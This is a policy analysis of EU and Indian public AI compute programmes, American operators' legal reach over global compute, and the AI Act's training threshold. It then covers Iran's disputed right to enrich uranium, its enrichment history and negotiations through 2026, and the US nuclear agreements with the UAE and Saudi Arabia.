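The European Commission, the EU's executive, announced the much larger gigafactories in February 2025. Four would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Private consortia would build and operate them. EuroHPC would join with member states to buy computing time, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). India chose a similar method for its latest round.

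Much of the headline €30 billion is uncertain. DW (2026) reported that €10 billion would come from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. But the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match, and anything more depends on its next long-term budget. Reasonably firm public money therefore comes to about €2 billion, or 7 per cent of the total.

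The EU would contribute up to €100 million to each of the four smaller projects in a first phase and up to €400 million in a second, according to Agence Europe. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes that the Commission expects a gigafactory to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. The first payment would therefore cover at most 2.5 per cent of a site's cost.

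The timetable for the EU's AI gigafactories has slipped repeatedly. The Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in June 2025 but did not open the formal call until 30 July 2026. By October no bids had come in, and the deadline moved from 12 November to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). In November EuroHPC announced an extension and listed a further date, 4 February 2027, on the official page, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Nokia, Telia and three other companies said that month that they would bid together for a Nordic-Baltic site, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026). EuroHPC has not chosen any consortium, so no gigafactory has received construction money.

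The Commission wanted the sites running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Winners have up to 18 months after signing to start operating, so a site whose contract is signed in the summer of 2027 could start as late as the end of 2028.

Delays may hurt the gigafactories more than the small size of the subsidy. In the financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its lifetime. A site with 100,000 GB200 chips needs more than 200 megawatts, so at the same rate a one-year delay would cost it at least $1.1 billion. That is roughly twice the maximum EU contribution to one of the smaller projects. Germany ranks last of the ten countries in the model because projects there take longest. These results suggest that the EU could help investors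 more by speeding up permits and grid connections than by increasing the subsidy.

### Sovereignty in European clouds

The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help secure chips for the gigafactories, according to european.cloud (2026). In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, the EU also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt American security requirements to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The EU was therefore willing to accept some of its supplier's conditions before it had chosen any gigafactory sites.

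In October 2025 the European Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework for a tender worth up to €180 million. It grades a cloud service from 0 to 4 on each of eight objectives, including whose law applies, who operates the service and where its components come from. Separate grades are more useful than calling a whole data centre sovereign, because a gigafactory with a European operator and Nvidia chips could do well on law and operation but badly on supply.

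Companies that sell "sovereign" clouds and AI factories have an interest in keeping the word vague. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) warn that these companies may end up defining sovereignty on their own terms. They compare them with the American and British companies that controlled Middle Eastern oil under concessions in the twentieth century, but acknowledge that the oil companies bought a resource from the host country, whereas AI companies present themselves as supplying one. A government can check a seller's claims by asking about each layer separately, as the Commission's framework does.

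### Who operates data centres outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often building a data centre at home gives a state control over it. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, a standard question about sovereign compute projects in each of 193 countries. When it found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They recorded 26 variables for each project and reviewed the entries by hand. They listed 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion.

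A company counted as the operator if it ran the data centre or provided its cloud services, but not if it supplied only money or hardware. Projects were weighted by investment because few disclosed how many chips they had.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including inside China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
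| Domestic, in other countries | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The American share is larger by investment because American companies' projects were bigger. Richardson and colleagues conclude that foreign companies operated about 53 per cent of the investment. That figure is slightly too high, because it counts Chinese companies inside China as foreign. Chinese companies held only 1 per cent of the investment outside China, so the foreign share was about 49 per cent.

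The unidentified operators are a bigger problem, because the American companies' share of the listed investment could be anywhere from 48 per cent, if they run none of those projects, to 84 per cent, if they run all of them. The list also includes planned projects, some of which will never open. Large American companies usually publicise their investments, while China and some other states disclose little, so the list probably overstates the American share. Investment is also an imperfect guide to compute, because building costs differ between countries and large buyers get discounts.

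Richardson and colleagues add American operators abroad to the 54 per cent of world capacity that one research firm placed inside the United States. If American companies operate 48 per cent of the rest, American law could reach about 76 per cent of the world total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). This figure combines two different measures, so it is only approximate. Using Epoch AI's newer figures for AI compute, leaving China out and applying the 56 per cent figure for AI projects to the remaining 18 per cent gives about 82 per cent. Both estimates suggest that American law could reach most of the world's AI compute.

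### What a legal hold on operators is worth

Richardson and colleagues cite proposals for governments to use their legal power over their own companies abroad. Cloud operators would keep records of large customers, check AI companies' statements about their computing use and enforce rules. Unlike export controls, this would work on chips already installed.

At present it is mostly an American tool. European and other third-country operators ran 12 per cent of the projects abroad, but these accounted for almost none of the value. The EU therefore cannot expect a European operator in Malaysia, for example, to tell it about a large training run there.

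A host government can also resist by forbidding an operator to hand over data, which forces the company to break one country's law or the other's. Richardson and colleagues expect states to settle such conflicts through negotiation, as they have with American demands for data stored abroad. In the Nayara case, Microsoft acted within days and without an inspector, which shows why regulators like this kind of control. India had no say, which shows why host states dislike it.

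The IndiaAI pool and the gigafactories would probably move some compute beyond the reach of American rules for operators, while leaving the chip supply under American control. Whether this makes AI less safe depends on how powerful the models run on these machines are and what the host governments check themselves.

### How close the programmes come to frontier training

The table shows how long each system would take, at full speed, to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's training threshold. A real training run would take two or three times as long. Every chip in the Indian pool and the AI factory is counted as an H100, which overstates India's computing power because some of its chips are slower. Gigafactory chips are counted as GB200s, each worth about 2.3 H100s, although gigafactories would have newer chips by 2028.

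| System | Advanced chips | Time to 10²⁵ operations | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI pool | 38,231 | 3 days, if it were one cluster | In use, divided among about 15 suppliers |
| Largest EU AI factory | 25,000 | 5 days | In use |
| Smaller gigafactory | At least 75,000 | 16 hours | No site chosen |
| Larger gigafactory | At least 100,000 | 12 hours | No site chosen |
| OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas | About 100,000 | 12 hours | Running by December 2025 |

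A large gigafactory that opened in mid-2028 would have as many chips as Abilene had two and a half years earlier. If frontier training compute keeps growing about fourfold a year, it will have grown roughly thirtyfold over that period. Faster chips will make up only part of the difference. The gigafactories could train powerful models, but probably not the strongest of their time.

The Indian pool is further behind because its chips are spread across many suppliers and cannot efficiently train one model together. The average project approved by August 2026 received about 39,000 GPU-hours. Even on H100s at full speed, that is 1.4 × 10²³ operations, about one seventieth of the European threshold of 10²⁵. The first round of bidding brought in 12,896 H100s, which could not reach 10²⁵ operations in a single seven-day lease even if they all ran together. A user could save the work and continue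 under another lease, but the seven-day limit would slow a large run considerably.

### Builder and regulator in Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks when the training of a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ operations. The developer can argue that the model is not dangerous despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers equally capable. The developer of a designated model must reduce its risks, report incidents, protect it from theft and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

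The rules apply to any model sold in the EU, wherever it was trained, so using an EU gigafactory does not exempt a developer from them or give the Commission new powers. Under Commission guidance, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most start-ups using public machines will stay well below that threshold. The Act also exempts models made solely for scientific research, which is one of the main purposes of EuroHPC's supercomputers.

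The Commission therefore both promotes and regulates European frontier training. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission did the same for nuclear power until the 1970s, when Congress split it up, partly because critics thought its promotion of reactors weakened its safety work. The conflict of interest is milder in Europe because private companies will own the gigafactories and most models covered by the threshold come from American developers. It will become serious if a subsidised European model fails a safety requirement and the Commission has to delay it.

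Public funding could also make oversight easier. The AI Act places duties on developers but not on data centres, so the Commission learns of a large run mainly from the company doing it. EuroHPC will be a major customer of every gigafactory and could require operators, as a condition of the contract, to report any run above the threshold. India has no law with a compute threshold, but officials can already see through its portal who wants large amounts of computing time and why. They would not see customers abroad who rent the same chips commercially unless the contracts covered them as well.

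On present evidence, these programmes do little to hinder safety oversight. They are small, their users mostly work below the frontier, and the governments that pay for them can demand information. The gigafactories could change that after 2028. It would be easier for EuroHPC to write reporting requirements into their contracts now than to add them later.

### Do compute rules favour countries that already have compute?

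Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins made the best-known version of this complaint in a 2024 paper on the "Compute North" and "Compute South". They surveyed where the largest cloud companies offered AI chips to the public. Compute North countries, unlike those in the Compute South or the Compute Desert, had chips suited to developing models. If governments regulate AI through the data centres on their territory, the Compute North can impose conditions on how developers build models, the Compute South can mostly control how models are used, and the Compute Desert can do neither.

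On this argument, governments have a reason to build compute regardless of demand from local start-ups, because a country with no chips would have little influence over rules based on them. By this reasoning, India's pool makes sense even though many of its chips may be idle. But the pool is modest and so is the influence it provides, since it lets India regulate users of Indian machines but gives it no say over training in Texas.

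The EU's notification threshold is the best evidence that compute, though it makes enforcement easier, is not a state's only source of power over AI. The EU hosts little of the world's AI compute, yet American developers have to notify the Commission about their largest models because they want European customers. A state with an attractive market can regulate AI that other countries train, and India, with 1.4 billion people, could do the same.

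This reply does not help a small, poor country without chips or a market that developers would miss. It could join a regional market with common rules or share in a multinational computing project. Otherwise it will be subject to rules that others write, and it has good reason to ask for guaranteed access to compute before it supports them.

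## Iran's claim to a right to enrich uranium

Countries without advanced chips worry that rules on compute will make their dependence permanent. Developing countries have made similar complaints about controls on nuclear technology since the 1960s, and Iran has pushed the complaint furthest. Its government maintains that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives it the right to enrich uranium on its own soil. The American government denies this, and since 2002 it has used sanctions, negotiation and finally bombing to end or limit Iranian enrichment.

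### What Article IV covers

Under the first paragraph of Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, nothing in the treaty affects its members' right to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, so long as they act "in conformity with Articles I and II". Article I forbids the nuclear powers to help other states obtain nuclear weapons, and Article II forbids those other states to make or acquire them. The second paragraph of Article IV commits members to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of nuclear equipment, materials and information, but neither paragraph mentions enrichment.

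Iran's *The inalienable right to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy* (2024), a working paper for NPT members, argues that the right covers every peaceful nuclear activity, including enrichment. It notes that NPT conferences in 1985, 2000 and 2010 agreed that members should respect each other's fuel-cycle choices. The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, has repeatedly endorsed a right to a full national fuel cycle. Iran's argument depends most on its claim that "allegations of non-compliance" should not limit any member's rights.

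The American reading is narrower. In *NPT Article IV*, an official speech to an NPT conference, Ford (2005) argued that the right depends on obeying the rest of the treaty, and that no state has to share any particular technology. Secretary of State John Kerry went further in 2013. According to MEMRI, an organisation that monitors Middle Eastern media, he said, "There is no right to enrich within the four corners of the NPT." Flynt and Hillary Mann Leverett, two former American officials quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus, replied that Washington had originally read Article IV as including enrichment under safeguards.

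The negotiating history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly supports both sides. *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (Goodman, 2026) recounts that American negotiators told other governments in the 1960s that the treaty would not prohibit safeguarded enrichment, and that the Johnson administration told the Senate the same in 1968. But the negotiators rejected proposals from several governments to write an explicit right to fuel-cycle technology into the treaty. The treaty therefore allows members to enrich but does not oblige anyone to help them.

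The treaty's permission to enrich also has conditions. Goodman, a retired State Department official, argues that safeguards create a presumption that nuclear work is peaceful, and that a state loses that presumption by working in secret. The Security Council can also order a state to stop, and under the UN Charter its orders override other treaties. Iran therefore has a strong case based on the treaty's wording, but its own conduct makes that case much weaker.

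### Brazil and Japan

Brazil and Japan both enrich uranium under safeguards, and neither accepts that doing so is suspicious in itself.

Brazil enriches uranium at Resende for its own power reactors. In 2004 it hid its centrifuges behind panels to protect their design, then agreed to give the IAEA a partial view. It holds that the right to enrich requires only ordinary safeguards, and it still refuses the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to places where a state has declared no nuclear material. It argues that non-nuclear states have already done their part, while the nuclear powers have not disarmed.

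Japan enriches uranium at Rokkasho. It accepted the Additional Protocol in 1999 and tries to earn other states' trust in its fuel cycle through unusual openness. In September 2026, Japan and the Netherlands, which also hosts an enrichment plant, co-sponsored a resolution against Iran at the IAEA, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Evidently neither government thought that condemning Iran would endanger enrichment in its own country.

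Iran sees a double standard that favours America's friends, and being an ally surely helps. But neither Japan nor Brazil carried out secret enrichment while it was a member of the treaty. Brazil's secret military programme came before it joined in 1998.

### Why low enrichment is most of the work

Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. The figures below are based on waste containing 0.3 per cent uranium-235, a common level, and on 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent for one weapon. *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (Davenport, 2026) uses the same amount per weapon.

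| Starting material | Uranium needed for one weapon | Share of the work already done | Work left, in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.7% | 5,500 kg | 0% | 4,800 |
| 4%, reactor fuel | 610 kg | 66% | 1,600 |
| 20%, some research reactors | 114 kg | 90% | 460 |
| 60% | 38 kg | 98% | 110 |

The early stages of enrichment take the most work because they remove the most uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 4 per cent enrichment there are 24, and at 20 per cent there are four.

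A large power reactor uses about 20 tonnes of fuel a year, and enriching the uranium for it to 4 per cent takes some 105,000 separative work units. Any plant that can do this could instead make enough material for more than 20 weapons a year. Inspectors can report what a plant is doing, but how much warning they give depends on the number and efficiency of its centrifuges and on how much uranium Iran has already enriched. Negotiators call the time needed to produce enough material for one weapon the breakout time. Building a usable weapon would take longer.

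### The hidden plant and the orders to stop

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant near Natanz. Iran replied that its safeguards agreement required it to declare a plant only six months before nuclear material arrived. That was a fair defence of not declaring the plant earlier, but in 2003 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had carried out other nuclear activities it should have declared. The agency's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred it to the UN Security Council in February 2006.

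In between, Iran suspended enrichment while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. In 2005 it offered to begin with 3,000 centrifuges. The Europeans offered guaranteed fuel in return for a permanent end to enrichment, and Iran refused. From 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to stop and imposed sanctions when it did not. In April 2006 Iran's first working cascade, or group of linked centrifuges, had 164 machines. By 2013 the country had installed about 19,000.

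### The fuel swaps of 2009 and 2010

A smaller deal nearly succeeded. The Tehran Research Reactor, which the United States supplied in the 1960s, makes medical isotopes and runs on uranium enriched to 20 per cent. Its last batch of fuel, provided by Argentina, was running out by 2009.

In October 2009 the United States, Russia and France proposed that Iran send abroad 1,200 kg of its low-enriched uranium, most of its stock. Russia would enrich it further, and France would make it into fuel for a reactor that produced medical isotopes. Patients would have received the isotopes they needed, and Iran would have had too little uranium left to make a weapon quickly. Iranian negotiators accepted the outline, but the government then asked for a simultaneous exchange on Iranian soil because it feared that the other countries would keep the uranium and never deliver the fuel. Iran had invested in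 Eurodif, a French-based enrichment company, in the 1970s and never received any enriched uranium from it, which made that fear easier to understand.

In February 2010 Iran began enriching to 20 per cent itself. Three months later Brazil and Turkey persuaded it to deposit the same 1,200 kg in Turkey while it waited for the fuel. By then this was only about half of Iran's stock, and Iran intended to keep enriching to 20 per cent. The United States and its partners rejected the deal, and the Security Council imposed new sanctions in June, with Brazil and Turkey voting against. The delay left both sides worse off, because the United States could no longer get most of the stock out of Iran by removing 1,200 kg, and Iran was further from having the sanctions lifted.

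### The 2015 agreement

By 2014 Wendy Sherman, who led the American negotiators, was calling zero enrichment "an unrealistic demand". The agreement Iran reached in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China limited enrichment instead of banning it, in exchange for relief from sanctions.

| | Before | Under the agreement | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | Up to 20% until 2014 | 3.67% | 15 years |
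| Stock of enriched uranium | About 10 tonnes | 300 kg, weighed as gas | 15 years |
| Centrifuges | About 19,000 installed | 5,060 enriching, all of an old type | 10 years |
| Inspections | Ordinary safeguards | Additional Protocol, plus checks on centrifuge parts and uranium mines | 20 to 25 years for the extra checks |

Iran also stopped enriching at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain that Western governments had exposed in 2009.

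The uranium Iran was allowed to stockpile contained about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, a third of what one weapon needs. Its permitted centrifuges could do roughly 4,500 units of enrichment work a year, so it would have needed between ten months and a year to make the rest. American officials put the breakout time at a year, up from two or three months before the deal. The extra inspections made a secret plant harder to build, because Iran would also have had to hide the centrifuge workshops and the uranium supply.

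Opponents in Washington and Israel objected that the most important limits would expire, including the centrifuge limit at the start of 2026. They also asked why Iran wanted a plant that could supply only about 4 per cent of one large reactor's needs. The plant mattered to Iran mainly because it preserved the country's enrichment skills and upheld its claim to a right to enrich. Neither side had to give up its reading of Article IV, but in practice the agreement allowed Iran to enrich. *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the ‘Inalienable Right’*, an April 2026 commentary from the Indian defence institute IDSA, credits Iran with normalising safeguarded enrichment.

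### American withdrawal and enrichment to 60 per cent

President Trump left the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits for about another year while it waited for European governments to make up for the lost trade. They could not, because European companies feared losing access to the American market. In July 2019 Iran exceeded the caps on its uranium stock and enrichment level. It reached 20 per cent enrichment in January 2021, then stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and reached 60 per cent that April.

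By 13 June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, 184.1 kg up to 20 per cent and about 6,000 kg up to 5 per cent. The 60 per cent stock was enough for ten weapons by the IAEA's standard, which assumes slightly more material per weapon than the table above. A single cascade of 174 modern Iranian centrifuges could have finished enriching enough uranium for one weapon in about seven weeks.

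No power reactor runs on uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Iran was stockpiling it either to trade or to be able to make a bomb quickly if it chose to, and the same stock served both purposes. American intelligence agencies judged in 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon, though they thought pressure to do so had probably grown. The IAEA had found no credible evidence of weapons-related work after 2009.

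On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time over uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked the next day, while Iran and the United States were still negotiating, and American bombers soon joined the attack. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. Iran barred inspectors from the bombed sites, though it agreed in Cairo that September on how they could return. Britain, France and Germany then used a clause in the 2015 arrangements to restore the old UN sanctions, including the order to stop enriching. Iran abandoned the Cairo agreement, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

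By then, Iranian officials said the country was no longer enriching uranium because its plants were too damaged. Since then, the dispute has mostly been about whether Iran may resume enrichment and what happens to the uranium it already has.

### The war of 2026 and the June memorandum

*In Iran Talks, U.S. Brings Tough Demands, Growing Military Presence* (Faucon, Ward and Holliday, 2026) reports that in February 2026 American negotiators demanded that Iran dismantle its three main nuclear sites, hand its enriched uranium to the United States and accept terms that never expired. Iran refused to end enrichment permanently but offered to pause it for some years. After that, it would enrich only for research reactors, to no more than 20 per cent, without stockpiling enriched gas. It also offered to dilute its 60 per cent uranium.

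Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, offered Iran free fuel for its research reactors for life if it gave up enrichment. The Iranians called this "an assault on our dignity". Witkoff took the refusal as proof that Iran wanted enrichment for its own sake. Davenport blames Witkoff's ignorance of the subject and notes that American fuel would have required a cooperation agreement that Congress could block.

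Davenport is right about the offer of fuel, but Witkoff had reason to worry about the size of Iran's proposed plant. The proposal included up to 30 cascades of modern centrifuges. If each had 174 machines, the plant could have done about 26,000 units of work a year, more than five times the 2015 limit. The Tehran reactor uses 5 to 7 kg of 20 per cent uranium a year, which takes fewer than 300 units to produce. Iran justified the rest by citing reactors it had not built. Davenport calls the plan an overly ambitious opening bid and thinks further talks might have reduced it.

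The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, two days after the last round of talks, and a ceasefire followed on 8 April. At talks in Islamabad a few days later, Vice President JD Vance asked Iran to renounce nuclear weapons and the tools for making one quickly, according to Axios' *U.S.-Iran talks end with no deal* (2026). By the arithmetic above, any enrichment plant of useful size is such a tool.

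The memorandum that both presidents signed on 17 June did not settle the question. NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026) shows that Iran again renounced nuclear weapons and agreed to resolve what would happen to its enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it on site under IAEA supervision. The two governments would "discuss the issue of enrichment" and reach a final deal within 60 days. Until then, Iran would keep its programme unchanged.

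Diluting the uranium inside Iran was a sensible compromise. Iran would keep the material, but diluting it from 60 per cent to 4 per cent would raise the enrichment work left for each weapon from about 110 separative work units to about 1,600. A rebuilt plant of the 2015 size would need about four months to produce one weapon's worth from the diluted uranium.

But the two sides still disagreed about how long enrichment should stop. Davenport (2026) reports in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that Trump had suggested 15 years, giving up his earlier demand for a permanent ban, while Iran wanted a shorter pause. They never got as far as bargaining over the length. The ceasefire broke down within two weeks over attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz. In early July Trump declared the memorandum over, according to Annahar's *Why U.S.-Iran talks collapsed*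 (2026), and the 60 days ran out on 17 August without an extension.

### Zero enrichment or a limit

The best argument for banning all enrichment in Iran is that a ban is simple to enforce. Any working centrifuge would be a violation, and nobody would have to argue about enrichment levels or planned reactors. Iran does not need enrichment plants for electricity, since Russia supplies the fuel for Bushehr, the country's only nuclear power station. Iran also built both Natanz and Fordow in secret. Its neighbours watch what it is allowed to do, and Saudi Arabia has long said that it wants the same options.

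Iran's best argument starts with the treaty, which lets members enrich, as several do without punishment. Foreign fuel has been unreliable for Iran in particular, and the United States left the one agreement under which Iran accepted strict limits. Attackers then bombed its plants twice during negotiations. A government with that experience has good reason to want a supply that nobody else can stop, even if it is expensive. This argument explains a small plant enriching to 4 per cent far better than it explains a stockpile of 440 kg enriched to 60 per cent.

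The record favours limiting Iran's enrichment over demanding that it stop. While the Security Council demanded a halt, Iran went from 164 centrifuges to about 19,000. The Europeans refused Iran's offer of 3,000 centrifuges in 2005, and ten years later the great powers accepted 5,060. Iran's stock of enriched uranium shrank sharply only after that later agreement, which let it keep some enrichment. Sanctions helped bring the agreement about, so the demand for a halt may have had some value as an opening position. Nobody can know whether Iran would have stayed within the limits as they began to expire.

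Bombing stopped enrichment, at least for a time. The American intelligence director told Congress in March 2026 that the strikes of June 2025 had "obliterated" the programme and that Iran had not tried to rebuild it. But the strikes also deprived outsiders of most of their knowledge of the programme. In 2025 inspectors could state the size of Iran's most sensitive stock to the nearest tenth of a kilogram. The IAEA now believes that more than 200 kg of it remains at one site but cannot confirm this. *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* (Davenport, 2026) describes reports that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into a tunnel complex that the agency has never inspected. The strikes of 2026 led Iran to threaten to leave the NPT, according to the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources*. A member can leave on three months' notice, which would also end its safeguards agreement.

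### Bargaining after a broken agreement

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Russia and China voted against and can veto any action in the Council, so the referral adds pressure but is unlikely to lead to new penalties.

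*Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reports that Iran replied that routine inspections were "materially impracticable" under continuing attack. Iran reasonably fears that attackers would use a list of its surviving sites to choose targets. But its safeguards agreement does not allow it to suspend inspections unilaterally. Western governments also cite the IAEA's view that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting.

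The American withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018 has changed what Iran will give up first. In December 2015, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia before it received most of the promised sanctions relief. In November 2026, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, said Iran would "not remove a single atom" of enriched material, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). If the other side changes its mind, Iran would find it hard to recover material held abroad, but not a stock diluted at home.

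Iran also wants the United States to make concessions first. It sent Washington a nuclear proposal through Qatar in early November, but would discuss it only after the United States had met seven demands, including an end to sanctions, the release of frozen money and compensation for the war, according to Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026). The June memorandum had given Iran early relief in return for vague nuclear promises. Drawing a lesson from that, the Trump administration now wanted Iran to make nuclear concessions first, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026).

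The legal form of a deal will not settle this. The June memorandum promised that a binding Security Council resolution would endorse the final deal, but the Council also endorsed the 2015 agreement, and the United States still left it. An American president can also revoke by order what an earlier one granted by order. Iran asked the Biden administration for a guarantee against this during negotiations, but that administration could not bind its successors.

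Qatar proposed a short first exchange that would have required each government to trust the other for no more than a day or two. On the first day, the United States would lift its blockade and release some frozen money, and Iran would admit inspectors to the bombed sites. On the second day, Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Talks about the enriched uranium would follow (Associated Press, *Iran is reviewing proposals focusing on Tehran’s nuclear program, officials say*, 2026).

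By 21 November the talks had stalled over the uranium stock. On 6 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the United States could either meet the seven demands or take smaller steps to build confidence, after which technical discussions could begin, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). His openness to smaller steps slightly softened the position Rezaei had stated a month earlier, that Iran would not negotiate until Washington had met all seven.

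## American nuclear agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

In 2009 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised the United States that it would not enrich uranium, and it now runs four power reactors on imported fuel. Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear agreement with the United States in July 2026 and made no such promise. The two states made very different commitments even though both fear Iran and depend on American weapons.

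American companies cannot export reactors, major reactor parts or nuclear fuel to a country that has no 123 agreement with the United States. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which gives the agreements their name, sets nine conditions for them (Arms Control Association, 2026). For example, the partner must keep the material it receives under permanent safeguards and get American consent before enriching or reprocessing it. Reprocessing separates plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb, from used reactor fuel.

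One of the nine conditions requires a partner without nuclear weapons to accept ordinary safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear work. The others mostly concern material and equipment with some American connection, so a country could meet all nine and still enrich uranium with no such connection, under safeguards, in a plant of its own design. Under the gold standard, the partner gives up enrichment and reprocessing altogether and accepts the Additional Protocol, which allows wider inspections.

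### What the UAE gave up and what it received

In 2008, the UAE had no enrichment plant, and its government published a nuclear policy that ruled out building one. The 123 agreement, which took effect in December 2009, made that policy a legal obligation. The UAE also signed the Additional Protocol in 2009, according to Middle East Eye.

In return the UAE got access to American nuclear technology, which it needed even to buy reactors from another country. In December 2009 a group led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation won a contract worth about $20 billion to build four reactors at Barakah, on the coast west of Abu Dhabi. The Korean design descends from an American one and uses American parts, so the project needed US permission. The US Export-Import Bank lent $2 billion towards it. The fourth reactor began commercial operation in September 2024, and the plant now supplies about a quarter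 of the country's electricity.

The UAE buys its nuclear fuel on the world market. In 2012 its nuclear company signed contracts worth about $3 billion with six suppliers, including American, Canadian, British, French and Russian firms, which together provide uranium, convert it into gas and enrich it. A South Korean company then makes the fuel rods. Because the contracts spread enrichment among European and Russian companies, no single government could easily stop the supply.

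Four large reactors need about 420,000 separative work units of enrichment a year. A plant with that capacity could instead produce enough material for more than 80 weapons a year. Because the UAE imported its fuel, its neighbours did not have to judge what such a plant was for.

The UAE also protected itself in case its neighbours conceded less. In a note attached to the agreement, the United States promised it terms no less favourable than those given to any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. If one of those states gets a better deal, the UAE can ask for the details and for talks on amending its own agreement. The United States has to hold the talks but does not have to agree to a change.

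American officials began calling the Emirati terms the gold standard, but few other states accepted them. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, counts 26 agreements in force, of which only those with the UAE and Taiwan meet that standard. Congress let an agreement with Vietnam take effect in 2014 without a renunciation of enrichment and reprocessing. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Washington insisted on this renunciation in the Middle East, and its talks with Jordan and Saudi Arabia stalled.

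The Additional Protocol is much more widely accepted than renouncing enrichment. Menton finds that Argentina and Brazil are the only American partners without it, and they check each other's nuclear material under a regional arrangement. Saudi Arabia is therefore typical of American partners in keeping its right to enrich, but very unusual in refusing the Additional Protocol.

### The Saudi agreement

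Saudi Arabia has no power reactors, but it wants to make reactor fuel. In 2023 its energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said the kingdom planned to develop the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", for its own use and for export. The commercial case is weak, since a 2022 survey by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency described Saudi uranium deposits as "severely uneconomic" to mine. The crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, suggested a different reason in 2018 when he said that if Iran built a bomb, Saudi Arabia would do the same as soon as possible.

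American and Saudi negotiators talked for more than a decade without agreeing on enrichment or the Additional Protocol. The Trump administration gave up the American demands on both. Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Prince Abdulaziz signed the agreement in July 2026, and Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August.

The Saudi agreement provides for a two-year joint study of enrichment, starting when the agreement takes effect, but does not oblige the United States to supply enrichment technology. If the two governments then agree in writing, Saudi Arabia could host a plant enriching to 5 per cent. The two governments could raise the limit to 20 per cent after a further study. By comparison, Iran accepted a limit of 3.67 per cent in 2015. Menton calls these provisions gratuitous for a country whose nuclear programme has barely begun. Other 123 agreements also require American consent for enrichment,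 but they rarely describe what might follow from it.

Saudi Arabia also agrees to work with "qualified suppliers" on reactors, fuel and the rest of the fuel cycle. Most will be companies with American licences or funding, though the two governments can add others. Westinghouse, a Canadian-owned reactor maker, is likely to get the reactor work. The 30-year deal calls for its AP1000 reactors, a project worth tens of billions of dollars, according to The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026). Two confidential side letters may cover both the preference for American companies and the terms for enrichment.

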